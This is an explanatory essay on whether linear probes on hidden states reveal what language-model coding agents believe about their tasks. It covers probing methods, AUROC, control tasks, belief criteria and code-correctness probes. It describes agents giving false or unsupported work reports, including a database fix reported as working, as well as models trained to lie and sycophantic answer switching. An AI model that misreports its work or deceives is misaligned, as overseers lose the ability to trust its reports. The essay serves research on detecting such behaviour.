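# Do hidden representations show what a language-model agent believes about its task?

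## How a coding agent works and how its hidden states are read

A coding agent is a software system in which a language model edits code, runs commands and reports on the outcome. While generating text, the model computes long vectors of numbers called hidden states, or activations. Anyone who runs the model can record these vectors, and researchers train small classifiers on them to predict facts about the agent's work, such as whether the code it has just written passes its tests. If a classifier succeeds, the vectors contain information about the task, but they may not show what the agent believes about it. This distinction is especially important when the agent's own report is wrong.

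*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. A user kept getting errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that should have created the tables, and told the user that the tables would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent rechecked the routine only after the user objected. The routine was discarding every SQL statement because each chunk of SQL began with a comment.

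A reviewer can check whether the fix in the first report works by restarting the server. It is harder to check whether the model represented the fix as working when it wrote the report. If it did, the report was an honest mistake. If its activations distinguished this fix from a working one, a tool that reads activations could have flagged the report before anyone restarted the server. The activations may also have contained no information about whether the fix worked.

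False reports of this sort are common. Yang and colleagues checked 435 randomly sampled reports from real sessions against the work logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%). In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted only episodes in which a developer pushed back. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of 16,118 such episodes, and its share grew over time even as the overall rate of episodes fell. Both studies compared text only with other text, so they don't show what the models represented internally.

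### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs. The harness, the software around the model, turns the user's request into a prompt. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists a directory. If the model makes a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the user without another tool call.

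The loop doesn't check the final message against the state of the machine, so the message ends the turn whether or not it is true. The loop also gives the model no memory outside the prompt. Codex sends the whole conversation again with every query, and caching earlier computation only reduces the work of processing it. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Any information about step 3 in a hidden state at step 40 therefore came through the prompt.

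The agent in mini-swe-agent, a harness that many research groups use, is only about 100 lines of Python, according to its project page, *The minimal AI software engineering agent*. It gives the model only a bash command line and appends every step to a single history. The log of a run is therefore the same text that the model received, which makes it easier to match hidden states to events.

An observer of such a run can find evidence of the agent's view of its task in its actions, its writing and its activations. In the database case, the agent edited the code and ended its turn. These actions are equally consistent with the agent believing the fix works and with it having no view on the matter. The agent's writing includes its report and its reasoning, which is the text it generates before it acts, though outsiders may not see all of the reasoning. In Bolin's example, the harness receives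 the reasoning in encrypted form, along with a readable summary.

Comparing an agent's actions with what it writes can catch many false claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report against the log. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A mismatch shows that the report is wrong, but not whether the model had represented the problem internally. The natural place to look for that is the model's activations.

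### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. The coding-agent runs recorded in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) had a median length of 36,000 tokens and 52 steps.

The model turns each token into a vector and sends it up through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as it stands, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After layer ℓ it is simply

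h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_ℓ

where e is the token's starting vector and each o is the output of one layer. What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention, one part of each layer, adds information from the residual streams of earlier tokens to the stream of the current token. The hidden state at the last word of a report can therefore contain some information about a test output from thousands of tokens earlier. This is why researchers can hope to learn something about the whole task from a single token's vector.

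### Linear probes

The usual instrument for reading a hidden state is a linear probe. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. Suppose h had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5. Then w·h is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, adding b gives 1, and p is about 0.73. In the two models that Silva and colleagues studied, h has 2,048 entries, so training the probe means fitting 2,049 numbers.

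Researchers used this method in 2015, when they trained classifiers on word vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) named these classifiers "probes" and applied them to every layer of image-recognition networks. It compares probes to thermometers because they take a measurement without changing the network. A probe measures how usable the information in a layer is. Later layers cannot add information about the input, since everything they have comes from earlier ones, but they can put it into a more usable form. The paper illustrates this with a photograph of a lion beside a hex dump of the image. The dump contains all the information in the photograph, but a person could not use it to recognize the lion in time to run.

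Similarly, a prompt that contains a whole program also contains, in a sense, the answer to whether the program works. A successful probe shows that the model's layers have put something correlated with that answer into a form that a weighted sum can pick out. A later layer could pick out the same thing, since layers also begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. But researchers fit the probe after the model's own training is over, and a high score doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe found. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, treats this as the method's main limitation.

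Silva and colleagues' experiment is a good example of how researchers train a probe on a coding agent.

1. They collected hidden states. Two open-weight models attempted 1,231 tasks from two benchmarks of real software problems, up to ten times each. The researchers saved the residual stream at every fifth token that the models generated, at five of the 40 layers, which came to 22.4 million vectors.

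2. They labelled the states from outside the model. After each edit they took that version of the program and ran the benchmark's tests on it: 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail. The label then held for every token until the next edit. If an edit at step 12 fails the tests and another at step 30 passes them, steps 12 to 29 carry a 0 and the later ones a 1. Tokens before the first edit carry the label of the original program.

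3. They split the data by task, so that all runs of one task fell on the same side. Otherwise a probe could learn to recognise a particular code repository, remember that most runs there had failed, and score well on further runs without having found anything about the code in front of it.

4. They fitted w and b on the training tasks. Fitting lowers a penalty, −log p where the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) where it is 0, so a confident wrong answer costs a lot. The model's own weights stay fixed. They chose settings such as the learning rate on separate validation data.

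5. They scored the probe on tasks that it had not met in training.

The label in the second step describes the program, not the model's opinion of it. In the database case, the label would be 0 even if the model took the fix to be perfect. A probe that predicts such labels well has detected something that correlates with correctness. This may be the model's assessment of its own code or a cruder signal, such as how complicated the original problem was. Even an assessment would have to meet further criteria, such as coherence and use, before it counted as a belief.

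### AUROC

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is easiest to understand as a comparison of pairs. Suppose a probe scores five runs:

| Run | Outcome | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | success | 0.9 |
| B | success | 0.7 |
| C | failure | 0.6 |
| D | success | 0.4 |
| E | failure | 0.3 |

Three successes and two failures make six pairs of one success and one failure. The success scores higher in every pair except D and C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. In general, the AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Doctors also use it to evaluate diagnostic tests. According to *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that it is equivalent to an older rank-based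 statistic.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss errors that matter in practice. If every score in the table were halved, the AUROC would still be 5/6, but the probe would give all five runs, including the three that succeeded, less than a 50% chance of success. The AUROC's advantage over plain accuracy is that a classifier can't do well on it by always predicting the more common outcome. If 95% of runs fail, a classifier that always predicts failure has an accuracy of 95% but an AUROC of 0.5.

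Silva and colleagues' best probes for whether the current program passes its tests also reach 0.83. How much we can conclude from that figure depends on what else could have produced it.

### The shuffled-label control

The probe's score may reflect what the probe learned in training more than what the hidden states represent. A classifier with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any labels, even random ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this on probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained a second probe to predict these tags. Since the tags mean nothing, the second probe can succeed only by memorising which tag goes with each word. The difference between the score on parts of speech and the score on random tags is called the probe's selectivity.

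A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored about the same on the real task, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random tags. Its high accuracy on the real task was therefore much weaker evidence about the language model, which is a major reason to keep probes linear.

Work on agents mostly uses a simpler version, in which researchers shuffle the real labels at random and train the probe again. In Silva and colleagues' experiment the AUROC then dropped to between 0.500 and 0.507. They take this to confirm that the signal lies in the representation and not in the capacity of the probe. It seems to me too generous a reading of the control, or at least

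 one that asks more of it than a plain shuffle can give. Hewitt and Liang's random tags could carry over to the test data because the same words turned up again. Shuffled labels have nothing that carries over to unseen tasks, so even a very flexible probe should land near 0.5. What the control does rule out is that 0.83 is the sort of score this procedure gives on noise.

The shuffled-label control cannot rule out that the probe reads a correlate, some other property that tends to go with the label. Suppose that failed runs last longer than successful ones, and that the hidden states encode how far along a run is. A probe could then score well above 0.5 by reading the step number alone. Shuffling the labels breaks their links with both step number and correctness, so the control score falls to 0.5 whichever of the two the real probe was using. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a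 review of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. With random labels, that inference holds only if no correlate could produce the same selectivity.

A better control shuffles the labels in a way that preserves the correlate but breaks any other link between labels and hidden states. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position, the place in the text where a hidden state occurs. Its probes sort hidden states into successes and failures, and some positions have higher success rates than others. Its stricter control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so each position keeps its exact success rate. A probe that uses only position would therefore do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. The real probes still scored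 higher, by 0.284 AUROC on average for one model and 0.263 for another. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between runs, which also preserves how often each label occurs at each position. On a task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, its control probes stayed within 0.002 of the 0.5 baseline over ten such shuffles, while the real probes were almost perfect.

Each of these controls deals only with the correlate that someone thought to hold fixed. For coding agents, task difficulty is an obvious correlate to control for. Hard tasks produce most of the failures, and a bug report may well reveal that the bug is hard, so a probe could rank runs quite well from information available before the agent wrote any code. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task prevents this, because the runs have the same bug report. Splitting the data by task does not, because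 signs of difficulty can carry over from one task to another.

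## When an internal state counts as a belief

A probe with a high AUROC can read information from a hidden state, but that isn't enough to show that the agent holds a belief. Similarly, a person can read a room's temperature from the height of the liquid in a thermometer without concluding that the thermometer believes the room is warm.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses three conditions that Harding (2023) proposed for saying that activations represent a property of a text, such as whether a noun is plural. The activations must carry information about the property, they must be capable of misrepresenting it, and the model must use them for its task. A thermometer carries information about the air temperature and can misrepresent it, as it does in direct sunlight, so it meets the first two conditions. A thermostat meets all three because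 it also uses its reading to turn on the heating. But it has no other states, such as one for whether a window is open, that its reading could agree or conflict with. Beliefs have to fit together, and Herrmann and Levinstein add requirements to that effect.

### Information, reports, confidence and knowledge

A state that only copies the prompt is a harder case than the thermometer. Suppose a test command outputs the line "12 passed". A probe on a later hidden state may well recover that the tests passed, but the state could be just a copy of that line. One way to check is to keep the line and change its context, for instance by having the log show that the command ran the wrong test file. A belief about the code should then weaken, while a copy would stay the same.

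*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) ran a similar test on ordinary sentences, using three probing methods on four models. A sentence should move towards "true" along the probe's direction when the context supports it and towards "false" when the context contradicts it. The models did take the context into account. When the researchers shifted a premise along the direction, related sentences partly moved with it, which would not happen if the direction held only an unused copy of the information. But irrelevant contexts also moved sentences considerably.

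A model's report of a belief is also different from the belief itself. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a model can answer a question about its beliefs without using any internal record of them, since it only has to produce an answer that fits its training. Role-play makes the difference obvious, because a model can state the opinions of a character who is wrong about the world.

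Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, measured this gap. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five generic characters from past eras. They then used a truth probe to score false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light. On their scale, 0 is the probe's average reading on false statements and 1 is its average on true ones. Training on 300 in-character answers made the model adopt the character's identity in 98.4% of tests, but it raised the false statements' score by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by these statements 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. The probe and the behaviour both suggest that the model was mostly performing.

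A more intensive method of character training had a larger effect, raising the probe's scores for the false statements by 0.124. The model defended those statements 62.3% of the time. Voicing an opinion and holding it therefore seem to differ by degree, and training can turn some voiced opinions into held ones. The probe is a rough guide to which opinions the model holds. Its scores for individual statements had a correlation of only 0.21 with whether the model would defend them, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probe may track how plausible a statement sounds.

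Confidence, the strength of a belief, is easy to confuse with two other numbers. The first is the probability a model assigns to its next token. An agent can be almost certain to write "all tests pass" because reports usually end that way, whatever its activations represent about the tests. The second is the output of a probe. Because researchers fit the probe to labels, an output of 0.9 means, at best, that about 90% of similar states had the label 1, not that the model was 90% sure.

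Knowledge requires more than belief, since nobody can know something false. If the agent in the database case represented its fix as working, it believed that the fix worked but did not know it. A researcher who writes that a model "knew" its code was broken needs evidence that the model represented the code as broken, in addition to the tests showing that it was.

### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees, and the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

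Accuracy means that the decoded state is mostly right about matters where we would expect the model to be right. It is required because beliefs should help explain why a model succeeds, and true beliefs are the ones that do. Researchers need settled, unambiguous facts to test accuracy, such as which country a city is in, because they have to label each statement as true or false. A state fails if its decoded values are near chance on such facts. A single mistake doesn't disqualify it, so the database agent could have had a false belief. However, the truth of settled facts coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners, and a probe that had found one of those properties instead of truth would score just as well.

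Coherence requires the states for different sentences to be consistent with one another. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a high value, it should give "Paris is not in France" a low one, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its value. The state should also extend to combinations of sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. A state fails the test if it represents both a sentence and its negation as probably true.

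Coherence cannot identify truth by itself. For any property P of sentences,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1

because the second event is the negation of the first. If P is "is widely believed", a probe for "true and widely believed" passes this test as well as a probe for truth does. Contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, shows how this can go wrong in practice. It trains a probe without any truth labels, by taking a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and minimising

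(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is large if the two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second is large if both are near 0.5. A probe that outputs 0 for every sentence containing "not" and 1 for every other sentence gets a perfect score. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, some of their probes found roughly this solution, and accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

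Uniformity requires that the same state, decoded in the same way, work across subjects. The test is to fit a probe on one subject, such as cities, and apply it unchanged to another, such as arithmetic. A direction that separates true from false statements about cities but has the opposite sign for plants fails this test, even though a separate probe for each subject would work perfectly. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity largely for practical reasons. An observer usually wants to read a model's beliefs about matters that have no labels, which is possible only if a probe fitted on other subjects still applies.

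A state meets the use requirement if it affects the model's output in the way a belief would. Researchers can test this by changing the state and observing the output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers shift the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should switch to the newspaper, and the state fails the test if the model still picks the umbrella. Real cases are harder to judge because behaviour also depends on aims. For example, an honest agent and a deceptive one both benefit from accurate beliefs about the code, but they may write opposite reports about it.

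### The argument from decoding to belief

The case for reading an agent's beliefs from its activations comes down to four premises. Each answers to one or more of the criteria.

1. A probe can decode a fact about the task from the agent's hidden states (accuracy).
2. What the probe decodes tracks that fact in this run, and not a correlate of it (accuracy, without the loophole).
3. The model uses the decoded state when it acts (use).
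4. The state is coherent and holds across wordings and domains (coherence and uniformity).

Therefore, the state is a belief about that fact.

For coding agents, the AUROC of 0.83 that Silva and colleagues reported supports premise 1. Task difficulty is the main threat to premise 2, and a probe's score gives no evidence for premise 3. All four premises must also be true of the same state, so the direction in the activations that is coherent must also be the one that drives the agent's actions.

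Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion depends on accepting the criteria. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness could grant every premise and still reject the conclusion. Herrmann and Levinstein ask when the concept of belief helps explain a model, and they don't try to settle that dispute.

### Probes and the word "not"

The best-known evidence against premise 4 comes from negation. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about six subjects, and the probes did well on subjects absent from their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b and added negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

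Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on three late layers. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on ordinary scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated facts, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to 53% to 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in slightly more general ones.

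If a probe completely ignored the word "not", it would get negated facts right only when it got the original facts wrong, about 18% of the time. The probes' actual accuracy on negated facts was between that and chance, which suggests that they picked up a mixture of signals.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) later found such a mixture in Llama-2, which had three separate directions for statements about cities. One separates true statements from false ones. Another depends on whether the statement would be true with any "not" removed, and the third depends on whether it contains a "not".

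A little algebra shows why this misleads a probe. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The truth of the statement without its "not" is then t·p. Suppose that a probe's score combines the two truth signals:

s = a·t + b·t·p

The probe's score is (a + b)·t for affirmative statements and (a − b)·t for negated ones. Training only on affirmative statements therefore determines the sum a + b but not the individual values. If b is larger than a, the probe ranks affirmative statements correctly and negated statements backwards. The model may still represent truth well in the direction that the probe underweighted.

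In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the balance between two truth signals changes across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the probes ranked negated statements correctly. The two signals were about equally strong at layer 12.

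Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reply to Levinstein and Herrmann and attribute the failure to the models. They also trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, for six subjects. The probes failed on all six for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This is encouraging for premise 4, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. They also chose a single layer for each model. For the 8B models it was layer 12 or 13, near where Poulis and colleagues found the two signals balanced, so the choice of layer may explain some of the remaining failures.

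Levinstein and Herrmann's result still holds for the probes they tested, and layer choice alone is unlikely to explain it, since they used late layers. But it no longer supports the general claim that models have no representation of truth that generalizes to negated statements, because capable models seem to have one at suitable layers.

### Probes in unfamiliar domains

The evidence for uniformity is weaker than the evidence for negation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. To test the probes on sycophantic answers, they asked the model science questions, asked again while claiming that the user was an expert who favoured a particular answer, and recorded when the model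 switched to it. The probes could hardly distinguish these switches from honest answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so the model does have a general truth direction, but training on a narrow set of statements doesn't find it. It is less clear whether the model uses that direction. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along domain-specific directions, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The state the model acts on may therefore not be the most uniform one, in which case premises 3 and 4 would be true of different states.

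Probes also fail when questions get harder. Poulis and colleagues tested them on lists of cities introduced by statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany". A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. In arithmetic, probes trained on expressions with two operations stayed below 0.65 on expressions with three. Wording also mattered, as putting a question such as "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the best probe direction almost perpendicular to the one for the statement alone.

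These results are a reason for caution about using truth probes on code, because working out whether a program passes its tests usually takes many more steps than counting cities. But the models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether they could answer the harder questions. The probes may have done poorly on those questions because the models had no belief about the answers.

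In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) removed this uncertainty by training 13 models to lie about beliefs that Cooney could verify in their written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did well when a prompt told ordinary models to lie, with median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. On the models trained to lie, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

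### Whose belief a probe reads

A state can also represent somebody else's belief. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) studied this with short stories and the model Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers followed the story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained two sets of probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One set predicted whether the statement was true, and the other predicted whether Noor believed it.

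Many attention heads encoded the observer's belief. Most predicted Noor's belief no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers predicted it with more than 80% accuracy. The researchers then shifted the activations towards states in which the character's belief is true for her and false for the observer. The model's accuracy on questions about characters' beliefs rose from 33% to 66% when the characters had missed a change like the swap, but fell from 95% to 85% when they had seen it. Random shifts had little effect. Directions found on one type of question also worked to some extent on others.

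A state for "the pitcher contains oat milk" can therefore be decodable, affect the output and transfer between tasks, and still represent what Noor believes rather than what the model believes. Only the version in which she misses the swap can show this, because otherwise her belief matches the facts. The same problem arises with coding agents. If a user writes that the bug is in the parser, a probe for "the bug is in the parser" might detect the user's opinion rather than the agent's. Following Zhu and colleagues' design, one could test this by collecting runs in which the user is wrong and the agent has seen evidence of it.

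A probe's readings can also depend on the role the model is playing. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe in Gemma 3 27B for factual answers to yes-or-no questions. To keep the probe from tracking the expected reply, they included training examples in which a user had declared "opposite day" and wanted false answers. They then replayed a conversation in which a model comes to describe itself as conscious. The readings hardly changed for general science questions, but they reversed for questions about the model's consciousness, so answers labelled factual now scored as non-factual. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings switched back and forth with the side the model was taking. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much weaker effects.

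Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, not a change of belief. Their result seems to conflict with that of Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that playing a character barely changed the truth probe's output. The experiments differ in their models, in their probes and in whether the role came from a long conversation, and nobody has yet established which difference matters. The placement of the statements may not explain the conflict. Lampinen and colleagues probed the model's own answers, while Sturgeon and colleagues probed statements in the user's turn, but the second team got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn.

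Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must be stable over time. The question matters to anyone who monitors a long agent run, because a probe fitted on short prompts may no longer measure the same thing by step 40.

### Inferring belief from behaviour

Another approach uses a model's answers instead of its activations. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from the idea that if a model has a belief about an unknown fact, a single number for the belief's strength should predict the model's answers to many different questions about that fact.

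The models judged 500 cases in each of three domains. They had to decide whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each model answered 16 prompts per case, estimating how likely the event was in three and making a yes-or-no decision in the other 13.

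Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three prompts. A set might contain an instruction to act if the probability of an event is above 33.3%, a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, and a statement that missing the event is twice as bad as a false alarm. For someone with degree of belief z in the event, the expected gain from the bet is 2z − (1 − z), which is positive when z is above 1/3. All three prompts should therefore lead to the same decision.

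Smolin and Wilder connect z to each decision with the equation

logit Pr(act | z) = α + β·logit(z)

where logit(z) is log(z/(1 − z)). They fit α and β separately for each prompt and require β to be positive, so that a stronger belief can only make the action more likely. Without some restriction of this kind the exercise would be empty, since a flexible enough formula could encode any behaviour in a single number. The probability that the model states when asked directly sets the scale of z.

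They then estimated z for new cases from the model's answers about likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, and also did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of outputs correctly and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. They also ran a harder test, predicting decisions in a framing or domain left out of the fitting. The best models' decisions remained highly predictable, with AUROCs close to 1, but weaker models' decisions became much less predictable and often changed with the framing. For instance, many weaker models needed a stronger belief to act when the choice was presented as a bet.

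Asking the best models directly for a probability captured more than 90% of the full method's predictive power. A model's own report can therefore measure its belief well, at least when the model has no reason to conceal anything. The full method couldn't detect a model that answered every prompt as though it held a belief it didn't hold, because z would describe the pretended belief.

Beliefs also varied between runs of the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which reasoning came before. Two runs of a coding agent might therefore differ on whether the same fix works, so a researcher comparing activations with behaviour should take both from the same run.

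The behavioural method could also fix a weakness in the labels used for probes. Silva and colleagues' labels describe the program, whereas a label based on z would record how strongly the model acts as though the program passes its tests. In the database case, z could be close to 1 even though the fix failed. A probe that predicted z in cases like this would have detected something about the model's view that can't be inferred from whether the code is correct.

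### Whether the word "belief" applies

Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no real knowledge, since it only predicts which words come next. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, a model that represents whether a program works can better predict the next line of the program's test log. This reply shows only that language models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that there may be no state in them that meets the four criteria.

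A more serious objection is that if a model's apparent beliefs change with the role it is playing, they may belong to the role, and the model itself may have none. The results from conversations about consciousness support this objection, but only for some subjects, since the readings for basic science did not change.

Defenders of attributing beliefs to models can answer with interpretationism, a view from philosophy that Smolin and Wilder cite. It holds that a system has beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, a belief that lasts for only one run, or that comes with a role the model is playing, can still be real if it predicts what the model does during that time.

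Prediction alone is too easy a test, though. We can predict when a thermostat will turn on the heating by saying it thinks the room is cold, but we can do that just as well by describing its switch. Attributing beliefs adds something when it also helps us predict behaviour in new kinds of situations, where no such simple description is available. Smolin and Wilder's transfer results are evidence that it does for the most capable models, but much weaker evidence for less capable ones. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. That disagreement matters little to someone overseeing an agent if both sides expect the same behaviour.

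So far the evidence covers single decisions about yes-or-no facts, and Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work. A comparable experiment with a coding agent would estimate, partway through a run, how strongly the agent believes its fix works. That estimate should predict whether the agent runs the tests again, how cautiously it words its report, and whether it would accept a bet on a test it hasn't seen.

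## Decoding whether the program an agent is editing works

Premise 1 requires only that a probe can decode some fact about the task from an agent's hidden states. For a coding agent, the most useful fact is whether the program currently works, because its reports to the user are usually about that. Researchers first tried to decode this for single functions that a model writes in one go.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared hidden states for correct and incorrect solutions to the same programming tasks and extracted a direction that separates them. In four models, this direction ranked candidate solutions better than either the model's stated confidence or the probability it assigned to the code. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) describes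 a probe that selects the most informative hidden states for each piece of code.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in a follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They note that the original method, at its best, picked the correct solution out of four only 41% to 63% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They tried 576 combinations of method, prompt, data and model, and no single configuration was best throughout. They also made pairs of programs that differed only in one small bug. For one benchmark, a direction fitted on these pairs separated them with high accuracy but was no better at ranking solutions that models had written. A method that works on one collection of right and wrong code therefore may not work on another.

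### Probes on a changing program

In those studies the whole program is in the prompt and never changes. An agent sees only parts of a large codebase and keeps editing it. Silva and colleagues, whose training procedure the first section described, studied this harder case with the models Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Both models ran in mini-swe-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro. The 22,714 runs contained 79,480 edits, and the researchers labelled the program after each edit for four properties:

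- whether it parses or compiles
- whether it passes the benchmark's tests (full correctness)
- whether fewer tests fail than at the start of the task (partial correctness)
- whether any test that passed at the start now fails (regression).

The table gives the AUROC after layer 1, followed by the AUROC at the best of the five layers that Silva and colleagues probed.

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
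|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 0.50, 0.57 | 0.76, 0.78 | 0.50, 0.59 | 0.73, 0.74 |
| Passes the tests | 0.59, 0.73 | 0.59, 0.73 | 0.65, 0.83 | 0.66, 0.83 |
| Fewer failures | 0.62, 0.71 | 0.66, 0.72 | 0.65, 0.81 | 0.74, 0.84 |
| Regression | 0.55, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.75 | 0.53, 0.72 | 0.71, 0.79 |

The probes for passing tests improve after layer 1, which is the best sign that they detect something the model has computed. For Qwen on SWE-bench Pro, the AUROC rose from 0.66 after layer 1 to 0.83 after layer 31, then fell to 0.78 after layer 40, the last. If the probe needed only the words at the current position, it should have done nearly as well after layer 1. The later layers might have computed an assessment of the code, or attention might have copied a test result from earlier in the prompt, and the rise doesn't show which.

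The probe for parsing shows no such improvement. On SWE-bench Pro it reached 0.76 for Laguna after a single layer, and no later layer added more than 0.02. One layer can hardly compute whether a program compiles, but SWE-bench Pro contains several programming languages, which are easy to recognize from the tokens. If compilation failed more often in some languages than in others, a probe could score well by detecting the language. The probe did poorly on SWE-bench Verified, where over 92% of the labels were positive, and it scored near 0.5 when the researchers trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other. Silva and colleagues attribute these failures to the different rates of syntax errors in the two benchmarks.

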